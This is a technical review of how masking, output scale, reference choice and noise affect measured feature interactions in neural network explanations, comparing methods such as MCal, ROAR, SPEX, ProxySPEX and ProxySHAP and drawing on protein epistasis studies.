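In principle, a better replacement could solve the problem. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) says a replacement should remove information without making the images too unlike the training data. It measures removal by how far the network's logits fall, and unfamiliarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation.

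None of the 11 replacements they tested did well on both counts, and those that removed more information generally produced less familiar images. A ResNet also made confident predictions for several images that contained only the replacement. Image generators do not solve this, because they tend to put back what was removed. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator used to fill in the missing background will put snow back.

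Picard and colleagues also examined two common tests of attribution methods. Deletion starts with the intact image and replaces the most important pixels first, while Insertion starts with a fully replaced image and restores them first. About 80% of the Insertion score came from off-distribution images, whereas most of the Deletion score came from more familiar ones. By the same logic, measurements of interactions at low context orders should rely more on unfamiliar inputs than those at high orders. Yet even with mostly familiar images, the Deletion rankings of attribution methods changed a great deal depending on what replaced the pixels.

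Their own solution is an image, optimised separately for each network, that produces almost no activity in the layer just before the output. It achieved a better trade-off than the standard replacements, but this result is partly built in, because with no activity in that layer, the logits consist only of the output layer's constants. Like learned baselines, the image does well on a measure close to the one its optimiser was minimising. A single patch of it also might not stay neutral when surrounded by a real photograph.

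### Correcting the output

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network and the masked inputs unchanged and correct the logits instead. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. They choose W and b so that the corrected output on a masked input predicts the class the network chose for the intact input.

The tests of MCal covered a vision transformer on three kinds of medical images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical exam questions, and decision trees on three medical tables. MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining on masked inputs did, although fitting a correction took only seconds. Retraining left a divergence of only 0.0007 on brain scans, but 0.17 and 0.15 on the two sets of questions. On two of the tables, the decision trees' built-in handling of missing values resulted in more bias than filling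 in averages did.

Based on these results, Sridhar and colleagues called the bias "a superficial artifact" of the output. But they got their main results with a separate correction for each masking rate, in steps of 1/16 for images and 1/10 for text and tables. A single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

The choice between one correction and several matters even more for interactions. If all four copies get the same correction, the constants cancel (b − b − b + b = 0), and the corrected interaction is W times the original. Each class's new interaction is then a weighted sum of all classes' old interactions, with the same weights for every pair. With a single score, a correction with slope w turns the artificial interaction of 0.8 into 0.8w, but also multiplies every genuine interaction by w. With several classes, W could remove a reaction that affects only the "crossword"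 logit, but the corrected output would then not depend on that logit for real crosswords either.

A separate correction for each number of masks can remove the count effect. In the example with h, the correction adds 1 to the output for every copy with one mask and 1.2 to the output for the copy with two masks. This changes each interaction by 0 − 2 + 1.2 = −0.8, which brings it to zero. An error in these constants gives every pair a false interaction.

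Differences in slope between the corrections can also create interactions. Suppose a network has no mask reaction and its scores are 4 with both features, 3 with only one and 2 with neither. If the corrections multiply these scores by 1, 0.9 and 0.85, the mixed difference changes from 0 to 4 − 2.7 − 2.7 + 1.7 = 0.3. Smaller slopes for heavier masking would be reasonable, because a network given less of the input should be less confident, so even well-fitted corrections can add interactions.

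The masking rates are also too far apart to remove a count effect properly, which would require a correction for every exact number of masks. In a photograph with 100 patches, copies with one, two or three masks are all closest to a masking rate of zero, so they get the same correction. The strongest count effect, at the highest context order, would remain. A copy with four masks gets the next correction, and the jump between the two corrections would appear as an interaction. Sridhar and colleagues showed that MCal improves LIME and SHAP scores on brain scans, but they did not test interactions.

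### Retraining on masked inputs

Another option is to make the masks familiar by training the network on masked images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to compare attribution methods. In every training and test image, ROAR replaces the pixels an attribution method scores highest with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls.

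Their control experiment replaced random pixels instead. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to recover 63 of the 76 lost percentage points. This is strong evidence that the original network failed mostly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

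Retraining on masked images does not show how the original network uses the masked pixels, because a retrained network can learn different rules. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, and their toy example shows why this matters. They fitted a linear model to 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. Removing the other 12 quickly lowered the model's accuracy, while retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed too. They count this as a success for retraining. But all 16 features shared a common source of noise, so the original model could use the other 12 to cancel noise in the informative four. If it did, it depended on those 12 features, and retraining hid that dependence.

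ROAR has other problems as a benchmark. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a 2023 critique, reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores. The mask's shape may also reveal the class, as with the sunglasses, and a retrained network can learn to use that shape.

Random masks avoid the problem of shape. Jain and colleagues retrained their networks with a random 50% of patches removed. This greatly reduced the ResNet's bias and made its LIME explanations clearly better than random ones. The transformer with dropped tokens changed little.

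But this kind of retraining also changes what v(S) measures. The best possible prediction for a masked input is the probability of each class given the visible features. With enough data and capacity, a retrained network approaches that probability, which is also what conditional sampling gives for a perfect classifier. Retraining may therefore replace artificial interactions caused by the mask with ones caused by correlations between features, like those the purely additive model showed under conditional sampling.

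It may also weaken the genuine ones. Input dropout, a standard training technique, sets each input to zero with probability p. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, prove that it reduces a product of k features to (1 − p)^k of its size, on average over the masks. The reason is simple: the product survives only if all k features do. At p = 0.5, a single feature keeps 50% of its effect, a pair 25% and a set of four 6.25%. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for four features, but that is the figure for three.)

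They also trained networks on 25 random features and a random target, so any effect the networks learned was spurious. Higher dropout rates weakened these effects, especially high-order interactions. In another experiment, they added k features and a new class to a set of news articles. The new class was the correct label only when all k added features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. Dropout thus helps by weakening spurious high-order interactions, but it hurts when the task needs such interactions.

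The theorem describes an average over masked inputs, so it does not prove that a trained network's interactions on the intact input shrink by the same factor. A network that can recognise masks could still learn the full interaction, but slowly, because only a fraction (1 − p)^k of the training copies contain the whole combination. For ten patches and a masking rate of 50%, that is about one copy in a thousand. Lengerich and colleagues show that the training updates for an interaction shrink by the same factor.

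*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a similar result for context order. If dropout leaves 50 of 100 features, the average output contains no interactions above context order 48, because a pair can appear with at most 48 others. This too describes the masked outputs, not what the network has learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) measured trained networks in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*. Most of the interaction strength was at low context orders, and dropout also weakened those interactions.

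If high-order interactions shrink after retraining on masked inputs, the network may have stopped reacting to the masks, as we would expect if the interactions were artefacts of removing features. Alternatively, retraining may have suppressed feature combinations that the original network used.

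## How the output scale and the reference point create interactions

The scale of v and the reference point can each create interactions, even with a perfectly neutral replacement. The reference point is the copy of the input from which interactions are measured. For Harsanyi dividends, it is the fully masked copy.

### One additive network on four scales

Suppose three features each add 2 to a logit that is −3 when all of them are masked. The logit is a plain sum, so it has no interactions. With two classes, the probability p is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), which is a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. The table shows the dividends for the logit, for p, and for two other scales common for language models, log p and perplexity, which is 1/p for a one-token answer.

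| Scale of v | Score with 0, 1, 2 and 3 features kept | Dividend of each feature | Of each pair | Of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.05, 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.48 |
| Log-probability | −3.05, −1.31, −0.31, −0.05 | 1.74 | −0.74 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 21.1, 3.7, 1.4, 1.05 | −17.4 | 15.0 | −13.0 |

On the probability scale, the three-way dividend is the largest in magnitude, although the network only adds. The first feature moves the probability off the flat bottom of the curve, so the second has a bigger effect and the pair's interaction is +0.24. When the third feature is present, the same pair moves the probability toward the flat top, and its interaction is −0.24. The three-way dividend is the difference between these two interactions, −0.48.

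The three-way dividend for log-probability is zero only by coincidence, and would be −0.41 if the logit started at −4. Perplexity creates interactions of every order, because each feature multiplies 1/p − 1 by the same factor. A set of k features has a dividend of e³(e^(−2) − 1)^k, which changes sign and shrinks by only about 14% with each extra feature. For longer answers, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Taking its logarithm removes the exponential, but log-probability is still a nonlinear function of the logit.

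The logit and the log-odds also differ when there are more than two classes. The log-odds of a class are its logit minus ln Σ e^z, where the sum runs over the logits z of all the other classes. Suppose class A always has a logit of 0, one feature raises class B's logit from 0 to 3, and another raises class C's from 0 to 3. No logit contains an interaction, but the log-odds of A are −0.69 with neither feature, −3.05 with either one and −3.69 with both. The mixed difference is about 1.7, because the first feature added lowers A's log-odds by 2.36 and the second lowers them by only another 0.64.

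Raw logits have a different weakness because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. An interaction in one logit may therefore have no effect on any prediction if the other logits share it. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, but it covers only two classes.

*TRAK* (2023), a method for tracing predictions back to training examples, uses the log-odds because linear models approximate them well. This is reasonable, but it selects a scale on which interactions are small. The "features" in *TRAK* are also training examples, so the linear approximation may be worse for words or image patches. Statisticians often avoid singling out one scale. For example, *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for probabilities, their logarithms and log-odds. An interaction in the probability matters to anyone who acts on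 the probability, but it is weak evidence that the network combined the features before its last step.

### What a change of scale can remove

An increasing transformation of the output scale preserves the order of the scores. If the four combinations of two features' presence and absence all give different scores, some increasing transformation makes the mixed difference zero if and only if the direction of each feature's effect does not depend on whether the other is present.

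"Never fails" does not meet this condition, because "fails" reverses the effect of "never". The mixed difference adds the scores +3 and +1 and subtracts the scores −1 and −2. Both added scores are higher than both subtracted scores, so the interaction is positive on every increasing scale. It is 7 on the score scale and 1.30 on the probability scale.

Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data*, calculated how often the order of the scores is enough to determine the sign of an interaction. For two features, which give four scores, 16 of the 24 possible orders determine the sign of the pair's interaction. For three features, which give eight scores, 16,128 of the 40,320 possible orders (40%) determine the sign of the three-way interaction.

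Their test ranks the eight copies from highest score to lowest and labels each one e if it keeps an even number of features or o if it keeps an odd number. If the running count of one letter never falls below that of the other, the three-way interaction has the same sign on every increasing scale. The additive network above gives o e e e o o o e. The count of o is higher after the first copy and the count of e is higher after the third, so some increasing scale can remove the interaction, in this case the logit.

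Removing every interaction at once is harder. Each feature must keep its direction in every context, which Crona and colleagues find in only 384 of the 40,320 orders, and even then interactions can remain. Suppose a scores less than b, but a and c together score more than b and c together. No increasing scale can turn such scores into a sum, because in a sum c would add the same amount to both a and b and could not change which is larger. Crona (2020), in *Rank orders and signed interactions in evolutionary biology*, found that changes of order beyond simple sign reversals are common in data on drug resistance in malaria parasites.

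A reversal of a feature's effect is easy to confuse with a reversal of an interaction. A change of scale may remove a reversal of an interaction, as it does for the pair whose interaction goes from +0.24 to −0.24, but it cannot remove a reversal of a feature's effect. An interaction that survives every change of scale is still not necessarily genuine, because the model's response to the mask can also reverse a feature's effect.

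All this assumes that the scale only rises. If it could also fall, a suitable choice of scale could remove every interaction. For example, if three features have weights 1, 2 and 4, each of their eight combinations has a different sum, so a curve that can rise and fall could map those sums to any eight scores exactly.

### Separating a curve from interactions

Protein geneticists have the same problem with physical measurements. They make every combination of a few mutations and measure a trait such as growth or binding strength. The mutations correspond to features, the trait corresponds to v, and geneticists call the interactions epistasis.

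In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) simulated five mutations whose effects simply added up. They passed the sums through a mild saturating curve, and a standard analysis then found interactions among up to four mutations.

To separate the two effects, they plot each genotype's measured trait against the sum of its mutations' average effects. A nonlinear scale makes the points follow a curve, while specific interactions scatter them around it. They fit a power curve to the points, use it to straighten the data, and compute interactions from the straightened data. In a simulation with known interactions, the R² between the estimated and true values was 0.93 with straightening and 0.24 without it.

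They then analysed seven experimental datasets, each with five or six mutation sites, in which earlier studies had reported high-order interactions. Five had nonlinear scales. After the correction, all seven still had at least one statistically significant interaction of order four or higher. Interactions of order three and above accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation, with an average of 12.7%.

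The correction changed many individual results. In data on β-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics, six of 27 interactions changed sign. Two large pair interactions, which the original study had considered important for the enzyme's evolution, almost disappeared. The original researchers had created the fitness scale themselves by ranking the variants by resistance and assigning them values from an exponential distribution. In another dataset, on proteins binding to DNA, pair interactions before and after the correction agreed closely (R² of 0.95), but three-way interactions did not (R² of 0.43).

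This is good evidence that high-order interactions can remain after a change of scale, but the 12.7% depends on the chosen curve. Sailer and Harms acknowledge that a more flexible curve would account for more of the variation. A power curve bends in only one direction, so it could not straighten a sigmoid, which flattens at both ends. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) avoids choosing a curve by fitting only the ranking of the variants, which stays the same under any increasing transformation.

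### Measuring from one variant or from the average

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that many studies overestimated high-order interactions because they did not fully correct for scale and measured everything relative to one reference sequence, usually the natural protein.

The terms of a reference-based analysis are Harsanyi dividends, with the reference sequence in place of the fully masked input.

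Park and colleagues instead start from the average over all variants. The effect of an amino acid at one site is the average of all variants that contain it, minus the overall average. The interaction of two amino acids is the average of all variants that contain both, minus the overall average and the two separate effects. For features that are either kept or removed, the reference-free term of a pair is a quarter of its Banzhaf interaction index, which is used for networks.

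The additive network's interactions on the probability scale depend strongly on the reference. Each pair's interaction is +0.24 measured from the fully masked copy, −0.24 measured from the intact input, and zero averaged over both contexts. The reference-free terms for single features explain 96% of the variance of the eight probabilities, and the three-way term explains the other 4%. But measured from the fully masked copy, the three-way dividend is more than twice as large as any single feature's. Without it, the remaining dividends would predict a probability of 1.43 for the intact input.

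To correct for scale, Park and colleagues fit a sigmoid together with the reference-free terms:

y = L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the sum of a variant's terms, y is its predicted trait, and L and U are the lowest and highest values that the trait can take in the experiment.

They applied this method to 20 datasets on proteins, including antibodies, enzymes and fluorescent proteins. The number of possible variants per dataset ranged from 32 to 160,000, with 3 to 16 sites and 2 to 20 amino acids per site. The table gives the median share of variance that the models predicted in variants left out of the fit.

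| Terms in the model | Without the sigmoid | With the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Single sites | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Single sites and pairs | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Up to three sites | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the sigmoid, single sites and pairs explained at least 92% of the variance in every dataset. At most 2% of the variants in any dataset were far enough from the prediction to suggest strong high-order interactions. Reference-based models with the same orders and a sigmoid had a median R² below 0.2 for variants with more mutations.

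The sigmoid mattered most when many variants were at the limit of what the experiment could measure. In one dataset on an antibody and an influenza strain, 99.9% of the variants were at the lower limit. Single-site terms explained 1% of the variance without the sigmoid and 97% with it.

A simple architecture can still contain strong pair interactions. In *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed 160,000 variants of a reconstructed protein that binds DNA. On a log-odds scale, three-way interactions accounted for only 2% of the variance. About half of the variance due to interactions came from cases where one amino acid reversed the effect of another, and no increasing transformation of the scale could remove those reversals.

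### Can high-order terms be common and explain little?

In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who had produced some of the 20 datasets, replied to a preprint of the study. Their main objection is that the two analyses describe the same data in different coordinates. If the double mutant has a trait value of 1 and the other three variants have 0, a reference-based analysis gives a single interaction of 1. Their version of the reference-free analysis gives 1/4 for the average, each single effect and the interaction.

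They also argue that the reference-based results were poor because each term was computed by subtracting individual measurements. Most of the original studies had instead fitted all the measurements by regression, which gives the same predictions as the reference-free model when there are two amino acids per site. They also say that explained variance is a poor measure of importance. In their simulation, the first-, second- and third-order terms had the same total size, but the third-order terms added little explained variance. Such terms could still determine which evolutionary paths are open to a protein.

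Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, call this position contradictory and attribute the contradiction to regression. A regression with only low-order terms adjusts them to fit high-order effects too, so the high-order effects seem to explain little. A regression with all the terms turns measurement noise into large high-order values. In their simulation with no fifth-order effects, the full regression estimated fifth-order terms larger than any others.

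This is a serious problem for real data, but the position is consistent. In the three-feature example, the largest dividend explains only 4% of the variance, even though the example has no noise and involves no regression. For n features, a dividend of size d for the full set adds only d²/4^n to the variance at order n. With ten features and d = 1, that is about a millionth, whereas one feature that always adds 1 to the output contributes 0.25. Both sides are right about what they measure, since reference-based terms describe the effects of changes from a particular sequence and explained variance describes differences across the whole collection.

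The dispute over the sigmoid is harder to settle. Dupic and colleagues warn that a fitted curve can hide real interactions. They simulated four pair interactions on an otherwise additive scale, and a plot of the results bent as if the measurements had hit a limit. Park and colleagues repeated the simulation and, when their model included pair terms, recovered nearly the same terms with and without a sigmoid. They also point out that a sigmoid can never explain why a mutation's effect reverses.

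Dupic and colleagues see less need for a sigmoid when the trait is a binding energy, since energies should add up. But in seven of the nine datasets on that scale, Park and colleagues found many variants outside the measurable range. For the variants that show no binding, Dupic and colleagues suggest that the protein may bind only when several mutations are present together, which would be a true high-order interaction. A sum passed through a sigmoid can look almost the same. If three features each add 4 to a logit that starts at −10, the probabilities with zero to three features are 0.00, 0.00, 0.12 and 0.88. This sum is hard to distinguish from an AND in an experiment that cannot measure values near zero.

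### From proteins to networks

This last question is easier to answer for networks. A researcher can read the logits directly, and they would be −10, −6, −2 and 2, which are plainly additive. The formula that turns logits into probabilities is known, so nobody has to estimate it. Other bends may remain inside the network, and plotting v against the sum of the features' average effects, as Sailer and Harms do, could reveal them.

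A network's output also has no measurement error, because the same input gives the same score, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness. If a researcher scores every masked copy, a large dividend is therefore an exact property of v, whereas noise inflates reference-based terms in proteins. Estimates from a sample of copies do have errors. The order test of Crona and colleagues is also more reliable with exact network scores than with protein measurements, where noise can swap the order of two close values.

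The argument for averaging over all variants applies less well to neural networks. Every protein variant in these experiments is a real molecule, and even one that no longer works provides evidence about how the protein's sequence determines its function. A sentence with half its words masked may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Yet for long inputs, a reference-free analysis, like the Banzhaf index, mostly describes the network's behavior on sentences masked to about that degree. A high-order effect could explain almost none of the variance in the network's output across these masked sentences and still matter for the intact sentence.

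Dividends measured from the fully masked copy don't solve this problem, because they start from the least natural copy. The intact input is the obvious reference for a single prediction, and measuring from it requires little masking for small sets of features but heavy masking for large ones.

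## Noise and sampling when inputs are long

The dividend of a ten-feature set adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so small errors in the scores can add up to a large error in the dividend. A 100-word text has about 10^30 masked copies, so researchers can score only a tiny sample, and their choice of sample limits which interactions they can detect.

### Why dividends of large sets are fragile

Suppose each score has an independent error with variance σ². The dividend of a set of k features is a sum of 2^k scores, each multiplied by +1 or −1. The signs do not affect the variance, and the variances of independent errors add, so the error in the dividend has variance 2^k σ² and standard deviation 2^(k/2) σ. This standard deviation is twice that of a single score for a pair of features, and 32 times for a set of ten.

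*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula for both AND and OR interactions. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) makes the same argument for a network that evaluates Go positions. If the scores are log-odds with an error of 0.1, a ten-feature dividend has an error of about 3.2, which is more than the whole score of "Her acting never fails to impress" in the first example.

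Noise can also create false interactions in smaller sets. Chen and colleagues count an interaction as salient if it is more than 5% as large as the strongest one. If the strongest interaction is 7 and each score has an error of 0.1, a four-feature set with no interaction would pass that threshold about 38% of the time. With ten features, even an error of 0.01 per score produces dividend errors that total about 54 in absolute size. If this total were plotted by set order, it would peak at order six even for a network that only adds up the separate effects of its features.

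A pair's mixed difference does not get noisier as the context order rises. It uses four scores in every context, so its error has a standard deviation of 2σ whether the context holds two features or 98. It can also be written as a sum of many dividends with larger errors, but most of those errors cancel. Noise is therefore a reason to distrust interactions among many features, but not a pair's interaction in a nearly intact input.

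### What counts as error in a deterministic network

Network scores have no measurement error, so it isn't obvious what σ refers to. Rounding errors are usually tiny, but independent errors of 0.0001 would still add up to an error of 0.1 in a dividend of 20 features.

The score may also be an estimate, such as an average over donor inputs. If a researcher draws new donors for every copy, the errors are independent and the dividend amplifies them. Using the same donors for every copy is safer, because every set of two or more features then has a dividend of exactly zero in a network that only adds its features.

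More often, "error" means a difference that researchers consider unimportant, such as faint noise in a photograph. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) added small random changes to inputs and found that the variance of the dividends grew roughly exponentially with set order. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) also found low-order interactions more stable, and checked whether large sets were unstable only because they contain more noisy features. The median ratio of noise to signal was about the same at every order, so noisy features could not explain the difference. An unstable dividend is weak evidence of how the network handles images that look the same.

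The variance formula also helps explain why networks disagree. Chen and colleagues extracted interactions from pairs of networks trained for the same task, including two sizes of BERT and two image classifiers with different architectures. The networks shared low-order interactions more often than high-order ones. They suggest that the unshared interactions may be overfitted or out of distribution. But if two networks' scores differed only by independent amounts of about 0.1, their ten-feature dividends would still differ by about 3.2, so networks that behave almost identically could have very different high-order interactions.

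Some of the instability comes from the extraction method. When Chen and colleagues ran the sparse AND–OR split twice on the same BERT model and sentence, with different starting values, only 21% of the top 100 interactions overlapped. Their method favours interactions that several networks share, so its higher agreement is partly by design. It also allows a small learned error in each score, limited to 2% of the gap between the scores for the intact and fully masked inputs. In the worst case, these errors could change a ten-feature dividend by 1,024 × 0.02, or about 20 times the gap.

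### Coefficients that do not amplify error

Fourier coefficients describe the same scores in different coordinates. They use parity functions, which are +1 when a copy keeps an even number of the features in a set T and −1 when it keeps an odd number. The coefficient of T is

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), summed over all sets S of kept features,

and the scores are v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all T.

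For "never" and "fails", the coefficients are 0.25 for the empty set, −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.75 for the pair. Multiplying the two single-word coefficients by −2 gives +1.5 and +0.5, the average effects of the two words in the first example. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the mixed difference of 7.

Each coefficient is a signed average of 2^n scores, so its error has variance σ²/2^n, however many features T contains. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* states the underlying property, that the parity functions form an orthonormal basis. The squared errors of all the coefficients therefore add up to the mean squared error of the scores. Dividends can amplify errors because AND functions are not orthogonal.

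The signal shrinks along with the error, though. Suppose a network's output is 1 when ten features are all present and 0 otherwise. The dividend is 1, with an error of 32σ. Each of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients has a size of 1/1,024, with an error of σ/32. The ratio of signal to error is the same in both cases. To turn the coefficients back into dividends, Kang and colleagues use the formula

I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

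If this sum includes every coefficient, the error is again the full 2^k σ². The Fourier transform reduces the error only if a researcher can set most coefficients to zero, which also removes any real effects in them. The ten-feature AND spreads its effect equally over 1,024 tiny coefficients, so a method that keeps only the largest ones would probably miss it.

### SPEX: coded masks

An earlier method searched for sparse dividends directly. *Learning to Understand* (2024) tested a noise-resistant version in simulations with 500 features and 500 non-zero dividends. But the paper assumed that noise enters after the transform and that the signal-to-noise ratio stays fixed. With real networks, errors enter through the scores and the transform amplifies them. This explains the practical failure that Kang and colleagues report.

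SPEX, their replacement, looks for a small number of large Fourier coefficients. For a text of 100 words, it works as follows:

1. Give every word a random code of eight bits. For each of the 256 possible eight-bit numbers, make a copy that keeps a word if its code and the number have an odd number of 1s in common. About half the words stay in a typical copy.
2. Score the 256 copies and apply a Fourier transform. The result is 256 sums, and each coefficient of the full problem falls into exactly one of them. If most coefficients are close to zero, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
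3. Find out which set of words that coefficient belongs to. SPEX repeats the batch 40 times and each time switches a chosen group of words, masking the kept ones and restoring the masked ones. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of switched words. The groups come from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, so the pattern of 40 signs identifies the set.
4. Do the same with two more sets of random codes. Whenever SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts it from the sums in all three batches, which can leave another coefficient alone in its sum. The process continues until no more coefficients can be identified.

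This takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls. In step 3, the "noise" is mostly the other coefficients in the same sum. The decoder is guaranteed to work if the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. The guarantee allows two wrong signs for a three-word set and none for a five-word set, and it doesn't cover larger sets. Kang and colleagues justify the limit by noting that the large coefficients they find usually involve fewer than five features, but a method with this limit could easily miss larger sets.

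The experiments tested SPEX on movie reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two question-answering datasets with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. The question-answering datasets were DROP, which requires reasoning over a paragraph, and HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two datasets. The table compares SPEX with LIME, which scores only single features. R² is the share of the variance in the model's scores that each method predicted on 10,000 new random masks per input.

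| Dataset and input length | R² of SPEX | R² of LIME | Coefficients in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 370 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 114 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |

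The number of calls to the network rose only from 16,128 for the shortest inputs to about 43,000 for the longest. For short inputs, a regression on all sets of up to four features did about as well as SPEX, but it soon requires too much computation as inputs get longer. For the longest reviews, SPEX's fit has fewer coefficients than there are words, so the network either depends on few words or has many small effects that SPEX cannot find. The lower R² for long reviews suggests that at least some effects are missing.

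In HotpotQA, people have also labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. The strongest SPEX interactions matched these labels better than those from third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. For one input of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction contained exactly the three labelled sentences. A general reaction to masks would not single out those sentences, so this is good evidence that the network combined their content. However, the evidence covers only a three-way interaction, measured with about half of the other sentences missing.

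### ProxySPEX: random masks and boosted trees

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many model calls to reach the same R². (This is not the Butler of *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*.) The method masks each feature at random with probability one half, then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the network's scores from the masks. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

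Working from the leaves upwards gives the exact Fourier coefficients of a decision tree. A leaf is a constant, so its only coefficient is for the empty set. At a split on feature i, let L and R be the coefficients of a set T in the branches without and with i. The combined tree has a coefficient of (L + R)/2 for T and (L − R)/2 for T together with i. Adding the coefficients of all the trees gives those of the whole model. Keeping about 200 of them preserved nearly all of the accuracy.

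The tests covered reviews of 256–512 words, DROP passages of the same length, HotpotQA inputs of 64–128 sentences, and image–caption pairs for CLIP with 60–85 patches and words. For n features, they used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. R² was about 15% to 25% higher than for a linear model. The total running time needed to match SPEX's accuracy fell by a factor of about three for reviews and five for CLIP, which was less than the reduction in the number of calls.

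Butler and colleagues attribute this success to a hierarchy among interactions. They ran SPEX on 20 samples from the review and caption tasks until R² exceeded 0.9, and took the largest coefficients. When a set of features had one of these coefficients, on average over 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature did too. Boosted trees suit this pattern because they add one feature at a time.

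The 80% is weaker evidence for a hierarchy than it seems, because the average includes single features, whose only immediate subset is the empty set, which will usually be on the list. Suppose the top 100 coefficients belong to the empty set, 59 single features and 40 pairs, and each pair has only one of its two features on the list. The rate is then (1 + 59 + 40 × ½)/100 = 80%. The paper also reports a stricter measure, the share of sets with every subset on the list. This share decreased somewhat with longer lists but still supported a hierarchy.

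A hierarchy of Fourier coefficients also does not imply a hierarchy of dividends. If the output is 1 only when three features are all present, the only dividend is the three-way one, but all eight subsets have Fourier coefficients of size 1/8. The rate is 100%, even though no single feature or pair has a dividend. The finding therefore does not show that large AND interactions grow out of smaller ones. Trees can also miss large interactions when there are no smaller ones, and boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation with only ten random five-feature parity effects.

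### Correcting a proxy's errors

The interactions of a tree model are only as good as its fit to the network. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with ProxySHAP, which splits an interaction into two parts:

interaction of v = interaction of the trees + interaction of (v − trees).

The method computes the first part exactly. Each leaf of a tree is a rule such as "a and b kept, c masked", whose dividends have a simple formula, so the method adds up the contributions of all leaves. This avoids the Fourier conversion, where the amount of computation can grow as 4^d with tree depth d. The method estimates the second part from the sampled copies.

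That estimate becomes less reliable for larger sets of features. For Shapley interactions of k ≥ 2 features, when sampling makes every number of kept features equally likely, the variance can grow as n^(k−1)/M, where n is the number of features and M is the number of sampled copies. With 100 features, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 1,000,000 for sets of four. This error comes from scoring only some of the copies, so it would remain even if every score were exact. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 features or when M is much larger than n^(k−1). Without the correction, any error in the trees remains in the result.

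In tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by orders of magnitude. But for tabular data with more than 25 features, including the datasets with over 1,000, the explained models were boosted trees, which Thies and colleagues acknowledge may favour a tree proxy. Their tests on neural networks with known correct interactions used inputs of at most 35 features, and the text inputs had 14. They also tested CLIP with about 60 to 72 features, but the correct interactions were not known. These results are strong evidence that ProxySHAP computes indices efficiently, but weaker evidence that it finds high-order interactions in language models with long inputs.

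### Random masks almost never come close to the intact input

Both SPEX and ProxySPEX report R² on uniform random masks, which keep each feature with a probability of one half. With 100 features, the chance that such a mask removes at most five is

[C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 5)] / 2^100 = 79,375,496 / 2^100,

or about 6 in 10^23. Among 10,000 test copies, the fullest would typically keep about 69 features. A high R² is therefore almost no evidence about how the network behaves near the intact input, where high context orders are measured.

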